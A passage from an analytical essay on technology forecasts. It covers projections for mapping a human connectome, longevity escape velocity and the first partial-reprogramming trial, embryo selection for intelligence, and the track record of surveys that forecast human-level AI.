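years per doubling = (2024 − 1986) ÷ 8.8 ≈ 4.3

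doublings from fly to human = log₂(86 billion ÷ 139,255) ≈ 19.2

date of a complete human map = 2024 + 19.2 × 4.3 ≈ 2107

At one doubling a year, the date would be 2043, just in time for Kurzweil's merger.

The inputs are sound enough, although the worm's figure covers its whole nervous system and the fly's covers only the brain. Using the map of the fly's brain and nerve cord instead changes the projected date by only a year or two. The starting point matters much more. In 2020 researchers published a map of about 25,000 neurons in the centre of the fly's brain. Between that map and the full brain map in 2024, the number of neurons mapped doubled about 2.5 times, or once every 1.6 years. At that rate, a human map would arrive around 2055.

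An exponential curve fits any two rising points, so two points can't show that the growth is exponential. Biologists choose an animal because it is useful and affordable, and then spend years mapping its brain, so the size of the next finished brain depends on which animal they choose and doesn't rise steadily from year to year.

Cost is a better guide to what is possible, but it still suggests that mapping a human brain is far off. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To bring that down to $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, which would happen around 2094 at the average rate since 1986. It could take longer, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. But most of the cost was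 human labour, which AI is now replacing, so costs could fall much faster than they have so far.

We would learn much more from a complete map of a mouse brain than from either calculation. At one doubling a year, the map would be finished around 2033, and at the slower rate, in the early 2060s. But a working model can lag behind the map by decades, as it has for the worm. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many futures with different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, rather than relying on a single trend. He found a significant chance of brain emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

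### Whether emulation or AI comes first

In 2008 it was reasonable to think that brain emulation might arrive before human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers could measure how far they were from emulating a brain, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far away human-level AI was. They also thought a convincing demonstration might attract very large investments, which can quickly buy microscopes and computers but can't buy scientific understanding as easily.

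AI is now far ahead of brain emulation. It already speeds up the tracing of neurons, but a computer large enough to emulate a person would also let AI developers run far more experiments, without waiting for a brain scan. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. Even with unlimited automation, chemically preparing a human brain would take at least several weeks. According to the same essay, emulation would be valuable mainly if it greatly reduced the danger from AI and a global moratorium on AI gave it time to mature. Achieving emulation first would therefore probably require stopping AI development.

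The reason to emulate a human brain is safety, since an emulated person would start with human values and a known character, while an AI's goals depend on a training process that people understand poorly. This advantage depends on an accurate copy. A mistake like the one that turned an inhibitory fly neuron into an excitatory one could change an emulated person's mood or judgement in ways that are hard to notice. Vinge's worry about enhanced minds also applies, since even an accurate copy of a trustworthy person could alter itself until it was no longer trustworthy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls the safety case weak, partly because studying people and language models is a cheaper way to learn about human values.

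Emulation research could also make AI more dangerous by showing AI developers how the brain works. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) counts reverse-engineering "evolution's solutions to hard computational problems" among the benefits of brain models. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) provides a small example, using the fly's wiring as the architecture of a program that controls a simulated body. If a partly understood human cortex were useful in the same way, developers could exploit it long before anyone could emulate a whole person. So far the risk looks modest, because detailed brain maps have contributed little to today's most capable AI.

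### What specialists expected in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They counted only systems that can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

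The median participant put the chance that such minds are possible at 90 per cent and the chance that someone will create one at 73 per cent. The median probabilities by date were:

| Created by | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 4.5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

Participants rated brain simulations the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, with a median of 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for machine-learning systems. But when asked what the first digital mind would be, they gave machine learning a median of 50 per cent and brain simulation 15 per cent, with 20 per cent for no digital mind ever. Some explained that money is going into machine learning and that earlier brain-simulation projects had missed their goals. One reason they gave for expecting human-level AI before digital minds was that brain emulation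 could come first only if countries coordinated a moratorium on AI.

These figures can't be turned into a date for emulation, because participants estimated the chance that a brain simulation would be the first digital mind. Someone could put that chance at zero and still expect emulations in 2080. The dates for digital minds also depend heavily on who answered. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The median for 2040 was 50.5 per cent among the digital-minds researchers but 15 per cent among the professional forecasters, although only seven forecasters took part.

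## Longer lives and higher intelligence through biology

If a complete map of a human brain arrives in 2055 or 2107, many of the people who hope for uploading today will die first unless medicine extends their lives, as some transhumanists expect. Biology is also one of Vinge's four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, since parents might have children with better brains. Both approaches are slow, because a treatment for ageing takes years to test and a more intelligent child would still take decades to grow up.

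### What longevity escape velocity requires

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Someone with 15 years left would still have at least 15 left a year later. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) worked out in *Escape Velocity* how fast death rates would have to fall. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. Death rates at every age would therefore have to fall by about 10 per cent a year to cancel the effect of growing older.

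If death rates stay as they are, a 70-year-old with a 2 per cent chance of dying within the year will have about a 13 per cent chance at 90. If death rates fall by 2 per cent a year, the risk at 90 will be about 9 per cent. If they fall by 10 per cent a year, it will still be slightly under 2 per cent, but that would require medicine to prevent seven-eighths of the deaths at every age by then.

De Grey expected this to take successive generations of therapies. He thought the first might add 30 per cent to healthy life, giving people about 20 more years in which researchers could develop the second. Those who received the first therapies only just in time would be too frail to benefit much from the next, but people a little younger would never become that frail. He calculated that if the 10 per cent fall continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to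 ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

He based his confidence on a list of seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage that build up with age. He argued that doctors could repair each kind and keep improving the repairs without a new conceptual breakthrough. But the first therapies would presumably repair the easiest damage, and people would then die of the rest. Each new generation of therapies would have to repair harder damage than the last, and researchers would again have 20 years to develop it.

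In 2004, de Grey wrote that effective human therapies were at least 25 years away and could be 100, which means 2029 at the earliest and possibly 2104. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, de Grey (2007) thought complete control of ageing would take centuries but expected something equivalent in practice "within only a few decades". According to Origo, Kurzweil expects medicine to add to life expectancy faster than people age by the early 2030s, close to de Grey's earliest date.

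De Grey also named an early sign, in which researchers would take mice from a long-lived strain, start treatment two-thirds of the way through their normal lives and triple the time they had left. He thought this was highly likely within ten years if the research received perhaps $100 million a year, and he predicted "pandemonium" when the public heard about it. No one had announced such a result by 2014, but the prediction is hard to count as a plain miss because it depended on funding.

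### How fast life expectancy has risen

Bostrom (2005) reported in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension* that the world's highest national life expectancy had risen by about three months a year for 150 years. That is a quarter of the required speed, and it overstates progress in extending older people's lives. Life expectancy at birth also rises when fewer children die, which adds nothing to the years a 70-year-old has left.

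Period life expectancy is also slightly artificial, because demographers calculate it for hypothetical people who live their whole lives at this year's death rates. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* instead follows real people born in the same year. For those born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year, and only 0.11 of that came from lower death rates at older ages. For later cohorts, the paper forecasts that these gains will slow by 37 to 52 per cent, depending on the method.

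| Measure | Gain in months |
|---|---|
| Escape velocity, per calendar year | 12 |
| Record life expectancy at birth, per calendar year | 3 |
| People born 1900–1938, per birth year | 5.5 |
| People born 1939–2000, forecast, per birth year | 2.4 |
| The same people, if future gains against mortality double | 3.8 |

The last row shows that doubling the future gains still leaves the pace below that of the early twentieth century, because so few young people now die that preventing more of their deaths would add little.

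"Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century", published in *Nature Aging* in October 2024 by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, examined some of the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019. Average life expectancy rose but maximum lifespan did not, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). The physician Peter Attia describes this as people getting closer to a limit that hasn't moved. The passage quoted in Farrelly's *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (2024) says that gains have slowed since 1990 and that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men.

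Supporters of life extension objected at once. The newsletter writer Ottsjo complained that the paper contains no evidence for its title. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues more convincingly that medicine has so far treated the diseases of old age one at a time, while researchers are now trying to treat ageing itself. The old trend might then be a poor guide to the new approach. But Olshansky and colleagues concluded that radical extension is implausible unless someone can markedly slow biological ageing. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely that is, and they can't work it out from past death rates.

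*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* gives a more modest case for optimism. Longevity is still improving in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. In the 1960s many experts thought that gains were nearly over, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease proved them wrong. People have also outlived several upper limits that researchers proposed for human life. This history is a good reason to distrust claims that progress is about to stop, but a weak reason to expect escape velocity. Bostrom's figure of three months gained per year already includes the breakthrough in heart disease, which only kept the old pace going, and escape velocity needs four times that pace.

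### The first trial of partial reprogramming in people

In June 2026 the Boston company Life Biosciences announced that it had treated the first participant in a trial of ER-100, a therapy meant to make old cells behave like young ones. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) called the trial a landmark. The idea goes back to the biologist Shinya Yamanaka, who found that four proteins could turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell. According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, nobody wants to go that far inside a living person, because a retinal cell that loses its identity can't function and may become cancerous.

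ER-100 therefore uses three of the four genes and leaves out the one most closely linked to cancer. A disabled virus carries them into the eye in a single injection. The patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks, and the genes are active only while the patient is taking it. The treatment doesn't change the patient's own DNA sequence. The company chose the eye because it is fairly separate from the rest of the body, so any harm should stay there.

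Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* gives the first results, from three people with glaucoma. After 56 days none had a serious adverse event, and two could detect fainter light across at least 28 per cent of the points in their field of vision. The safety board has let the company triple the dose. This is encouraging for a first dose, but everyone knew who was getting the treatment, and practice alone can improve results on this kind of eye test. Inc. Russia rightly says it is too early to draw conclusions.

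NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026) says that the method restored lost vision in elderly mice and monkeys. But according to the company's own summary, researchers measured electrical responses in the monkeys' eyes and did not give them the behavioural vision test that the rodents took.

DecenTrialz's *Phase 1 Study to Check Safety of Single Dose ER-100 in Adults* lists 18 participants and a total duration of 252 weeks. Counted from June 2026, that runs to spring 2031, when the early 2030s of Kurzweil's forecast will already have begun. By then the trial could show that the treatment is reasonably safe in the eye, and perhaps that it helps some patients see, but it won't show whether it helps people live longer.

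The trial is relevant to a disagreement about what ageing is. David Sinclair, a co-founder of the company, thinks that cells age largely because they lose information about which genes to use, and that this damage is reversible. If he is right, one kind of treatment might help many organs. If de Grey's seven kinds of damage matter more, restoring gene activity would leave several of them in place. The two men already disagreed in 2004, when de Grey criticised Sinclair for expecting a gain of only about 30 per cent.

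Showing that a treatment extends life would take a much larger trial. Suppose 1,000 people aged 70 receive a drug that halves their risk of death, and another 1,000 don't. With the death rates used above, about 60 people in the first group and 116 in the second would die within five years, a clear difference. But halving the risk of death only lowers it to that of a person about seven years younger. A trial that began tomorrow and succeeded completely would produce results in the early 2030s and demonstrate one such gain, while escape velocity requires gains like this to keep coming.

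AI might find treatments faster, which would make Kurzweil's date more plausible. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity's Time in the Sun* warns against relying on this. Cutting a year of laboratory work to six months doesn't shorten the time needed to found a company, raise money and satisfy regulators, at least while people do those things. The article also warns that supporters who expect to be rescued may stop working for the cure.

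### How selection among embryos works

Fertility clinics often produce several embryos for one couple. A technician can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score. Companies already sell this for health. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's claim that most of its customers gain one to four years of healthy life. The article's own test of the company's index on a set of twenty embryos gave a gain of 1.66 years.

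For intelligence, the expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and how good the score is:

expected gain in IQ points = i × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The division by two accounts for siblings having only half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population. The multiplier i is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo typically scores above the average one, which is 1.54 for ten embryos.

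*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the best-known estimate. According to Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), it assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's embryos, so choosing the best of ten gains 11.5 points. In the formula, this corresponds to a score that explains half of all differences in IQ, and nobody had such a score in 2014.

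Later estimates used real genetic data and came out lower. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated an upper limit of 9 points from ten embryos, and about 3 points with the best genetic score available in 2016. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the upper limit at 6 points, based on a study of siblings in which common variants explained only 14 per cent of the differences. Studies of unrelated people give higher figures, but their scores partly reflect family background, which all of a couple's embryos share. The best score in The Infinitesimal's article explains 4.9 per cent of the differences.

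The table applies the formula to these three values.

| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom (50%) | Upper limit from siblings (14%) | Existing score (4.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

The upper limit may be too low, because researchers often measure intelligence with short tests, and random errors hide part of the genetic effect. If 40 per cent of the variation in test results were noise, the limit for ten embryos would be about 8 points. The same person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart.

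Expected gains in real clinics are smaller than those in the table, because the median number of embryos is about five and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Gwern included such losses for two groups of patients, the expected gain with the 2016 score fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points. The scores also work best for people of European descent, as Medical Xpress (2019) notes. The embryo that ranks highest for IQ may also rank lowest for something else the parents want.

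The economist Robin Hanson has argued against rapid intelligence explosions because the easy gains run out first. Embryo selection is an example. Going from two embryos to ten adds about 4 points at the sibling limit, and a further hundredfold increase to a thousand adds only 7 more. The large gains in life expectancy also came first, among children.

### Why a generation limits the speed

A couple who decided today to use embryo selection could have a child in 2027. If that child became a researcher at 25, they would start work in 2052, seven years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. Over those 25 years, computing power that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 33 million.

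The selected children could later select among their own embryos. At 6 points per generation, a gain of 30 points would take five generations. With 25 years between generations, the fifth would be born in 2127 and start work around 2152. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects to be significant but probably not drastic over 50 years, with larger effects building up over several generations.

They also described iterated embryo selection, which would avoid most of the waiting. Laboratory workers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these to make new embryos and select again. Nobody would be born until the last round. Ten rounds would take about five years instead of 250. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says this could raise a trait by several standard deviations and might be a path to superintelligence.

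The main obstacle is making working human sperm and eggs from stem cells. Gwern estimated that the method was more than ten years away, perhaps decades, and noted that the field has no cost curve to extrapolate from. The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raised them, and inbreeding would be a danger without many donors. It is unclear whether a score built from data on ordinary people would predict anything about a genome far outside the ordinary range.

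Gene editing would change the embryo's DNA directly, so it wouldn't depend on having many embryos to choose from. But each variant has a tiny effect, so a large gain would need a great many edits, each with some risk of damaging the cell. Editors would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A polygenic score can help choose an embryo using a variant that has no effect itself but tends to be inherited with one that does, whereas editing that variant would achieve nothing. Making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away", Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. His company sells embryo selection, so he isn't neutral, but Gwern's list of technical problems supports his estimate.

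Neither method shortens the time the resulting children take to grow up. If iterated selection became possible in 2036 and ten rounds took five years, the first children would be born around 2042 and turn 25 around 2067.

### The case for cleverer people first

Some people who worry about superintelligence want there to be smarter humans before anyone builds it. Making a machine's goals safe is a hard intellectual problem, and smarter people might be more likely to solve it. They would still have human brains and upbringings. MIRI, the AI research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, gave this reason in *New Paper* for its interest in Shulman and Bostrom's work, and later supported human enhancement more openly.

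Iterated selection attracted more interest than ordinary selection because a larger rise in average IQ would produce far more people with very high scores. Among 10,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 14 would score above 145. Raising the average by 6 points would increase that to about 47. Raising it by 30 would increase it to nearly 1,600, enough to enlarge a small research field.

Cleverer people could also build dangerous AI sooner, and using a polygenic score to select for intelligence would not also select for caution. Early iterated selection would probably be expensive enough to create the kind of elite that Vinge's reviewer feared. Supporters might reply that the children would take 25 years to grow up, which would give parents, teachers and governments time to see the change coming and respond, while a new AI model gives them no such time.

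But that advantage is available only if AI arrives late enough. A research programme that begins with children born in 2027 can't help with a machine that arrives in 2029, or in 2045. Anyone who relies on it must also explain how to delay superintelligence until at least the 2050s, or until the late 2060s if the programme uses iterated selection.

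## How well such forecasts have done, and what surveys now say

Anyone with a plan for steering the Singularity, such as making people cleverer before superintelligence arrives, needs to know how much time there is. Forecasters have been naming dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* records his deadline as 1985 and Good's as 2000.

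### Ninety-five dated predictions

The best-known attempt to check such dates is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). For the paper, two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50 per cent chance if they gave one. Some people had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI. He left their dates unchanged because there were few of them, split about evenly between weaker and stronger.

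This makes the predictions comparable but can distort them. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, so a forecast that is still open in late 2026 would count as a miss.

Seven of the predicted dates fell after 2100, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Two dates that far apart can't both be nearly right, so Armstrong and Sotala took the spread as strong evidence that the experts weren't predicting well.

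The dates did cluster, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting AI 16 to 25 years away. A post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions*, leaves out predictions of more than 75 years and finds that 40 per cent of the rest put AI 15 to 25 years away. One explanation is that a date twenty years off makes the predictor's work seem relevant but can't embarrass them during their current career. A less cynical one is that people say "twenty years" as a round number when they think something is possible but not close.

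### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, an often-repeated finding that came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data never divided people into experts and non-experts. The misread column recorded how each person had reached their date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave a bare opinion therefore counted as an expert, while one who argued from a model counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil, Good and Moravec appeared in both groups.

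Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by each predictor's actual field. In the table, AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more than the others.

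Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but still concluded that experts predict AI badly. He based this on the disagreement between experts, the failed predictions and the psychological research on expertise. That evidence is enough to doubt any single expert's date, but the 2012 study no longer shows that expertise adds nothing to a forecast.

### Why experts can't learn from their mistakes

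Psychological research finds that experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and, above all, when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI for 2045 gets only one result and may not live to see it. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala could name for AI prediction is that people expect and allow for errors.

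Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between grind and insight. Grind is progress that mostly takes labour and money, such as a new generation of chips, and people can often estimate how long it will take. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. People who argue that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed are assuming that only grind is left, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that this assumption often goes undefended.

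AI has improved a great deal since 2012 through more computing power and data, which suggests that steady, incremental work had been underrated. But you can't predict from steady overall progress when a particular ability will appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Language models improved at this sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew.

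Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to judge by building explicit models and including short-range predictions. Kurzweil did both, so volunteers could score his predictions. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also works from a model. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded that predictions from models are better than those from judgement alone.

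They also found that a forecast's apparent quality can be a poor guide to its accuracy. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded AI as a field, would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day, but it was very inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised AI researchers, was much closer to the truth.

### The Maes–Garreau law

Critics of the Singularity sometimes suspect that its supporters choose dates they can live to see. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of Wired stated this suspicion as the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most hopeful predictions about a technology fall just inside the predictor's own lifetime. He named it after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had listed people who publicly predicted mind uploading and compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled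 that the two matched in every case, but nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, about 9 would have been that close.

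AI Impacts used a different test. If the law were true, a 30-year-old would tend to predict a wait of about fifty years and a 60-year-old a wait of about twenty, so age and predicted wait would be strongly correlated. The actual correlation was −0.017, which means that age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation in the predictions.

The law may still apply to technologies that would save the predictor's life. AI Impacts suggests that these include uploading and the Singularity, but not human-level AI. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, expects longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s, when he would be in his mid-eighties. His forecast fits the law well, but one case can't confirm the law, and his date could be right even though it is convenient for him.

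### The AI Impacts surveys

People who forecast a striking date may be more likely to publish it. A survey reduces this problem by asking a whole group the same question. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences about when they expect "high-level machine intelligence".

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also asks them to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone would use them, and to assume that science continues without a major disruption.

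Some people estimate the probability that such machines will exist by three given years. Others name the years in which the probability will reach three given levels. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the machines will exist by year t. The published date is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50 per cent.

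Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the latest survey round. AI Impacts asked the questions in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The table's last column gives answers to a separate question about occupations.

| Asked in | Sample | 50% chance of machines doing every task | Years away | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
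|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 2061 | 45 | Much later |
| 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Secondary accounts of the 2022 result differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives 2060, but the survey's own figure is 36.6 years, which is early 2059 if counted from the middle of 2022. According to the survey page, the timeline had also become about eight years shorter since 2016. The expected wait did shorten by that much, but six years had passed, so the expected date moved only about two years earlier.

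The 2024 survey has some weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard back from about 10 per cent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so the 2042 estimate predates all the models released in 2025 and 2026.

In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Only a third thought that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would likely become more than ten times faster in under five years. That suggests most didn't expect a sudden takeoff. However, the two-year and thirty-year periods start once machines can do every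 task, and AI might take over AI research long before that.

The researchers are divided on how fast AI should progress. In 2024, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if progress were faster over the next five years, 29 per cent chose the current speed and 34 per cent chose slower progress.

### How the wording changes the date

The question about occupations is when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but it was 105 years later in the 2022 survey, 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024.

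According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. Perhaps people who picture a surgeon or a plumber think of obstacles that don't occur to them when they read "every task". If so, the later date may be more carefully considered. But researchers may know more about what machines can do than about what surgeons and plumbers do, which is a reason to prefer the earlier date.

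You could also treat the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing and combine the answers. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives 2073 as the combined date for 2023, so the same survey can support 2047, 2073 or 2116.

The wording also affects answers about risk. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the chance that this will happen because people are unable to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* looked into two of the main surveys and concluded that the results are extremely sensitive to survey design.

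Even a clear question can use a misleading milestone. If AI has to do every task, the date depends on the last ability to reach human level. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, observed in 2016 that AI might have surpassed people at most other things before that date. Suppose AI surpasses people at all desk work in 2032 but can't repair an old house until 2055. Someone who foresaw this perfectly would answer 2055, although the change that matters most for the Singularity would have come 23 years earlier.

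### What other groups expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", from June 2026, reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. AGI here means AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

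These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. For someone who holds both views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent.

This person's overall chance reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), some time after 2050. Quoting 2050 as the experts' even-odds date therefore makes the panel sound slightly more optimistic than it is.

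The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and the institute asked its question more than a year later. The definition can't explain the later date, which may come from who was asked or from the requirement that most of the panel agree.

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. In July 2026, its AGI forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Metaculus decides such questions with lists of specific tests, which an AI could pass while still failing at many jobs. A commenter on *When do experts think human level AI will be created* objected to presenting Metaculus forecasts as expert predictions. Its users may still forecast well, but their forecasts are weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

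Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years. The poll's definition of AGI was much looser, requiring only that AI match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

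Of these researchers, 52.4 per cent also thought AGI needs a fundamental discovery. At least 18 per cent of the sample must hold that view and also be among the 66 per cent who said AGI exists or will come within five years. Some researchers therefore expect a fundamental discovery within a few years, the kind of event Armstrong and Sotala thought nobody could predict the timing of.

| Who answered | When | What AI has to do | Middle date |
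|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | Beat leading professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Meet the terms for "weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Meet the terms for the "first general AI system" | 2032 |
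| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | Match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that staff at Anthropic, which develops AI, expect faster progress than US adults do. Among the staff, 91 per cent said AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

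Anthropic's staff know the technology well and use it more effectively than most people. They also chose to work there, probably in part because they expect AI to be important, and many would profit if it is. A survey that included more of them would give earlier dates, but it isn't obvious that the dates would be more accurate.

### Signs that recent forecasts were too slow

The AI Impacts date has moved earlier in every round, by 2 years, then 12, then 5. If researchers had been using the evidence well, new evidence should have moved the date later about as often as earlier. Three rounds are too few to prove much, and the largest change came when AI Impacts expanded its sample to six conferences and journals. But that change also followed the release of ChatGPT, so the new sample is unlikely to explain all of it.

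It is better to compare forecasts with events than with later surveys, which can show only that researchers changed their minds. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter at 30 per cent. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that by late 2026 a model had reportedly solved one.

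If the proof holds up, this came sooner than even the optimists expected. The pessimists gave AI a 30 per cent chance of success by 2040, and one success at those odds doesn't clearly show they were wrong. But they would presumably have given a far lower chance of success by 2026.

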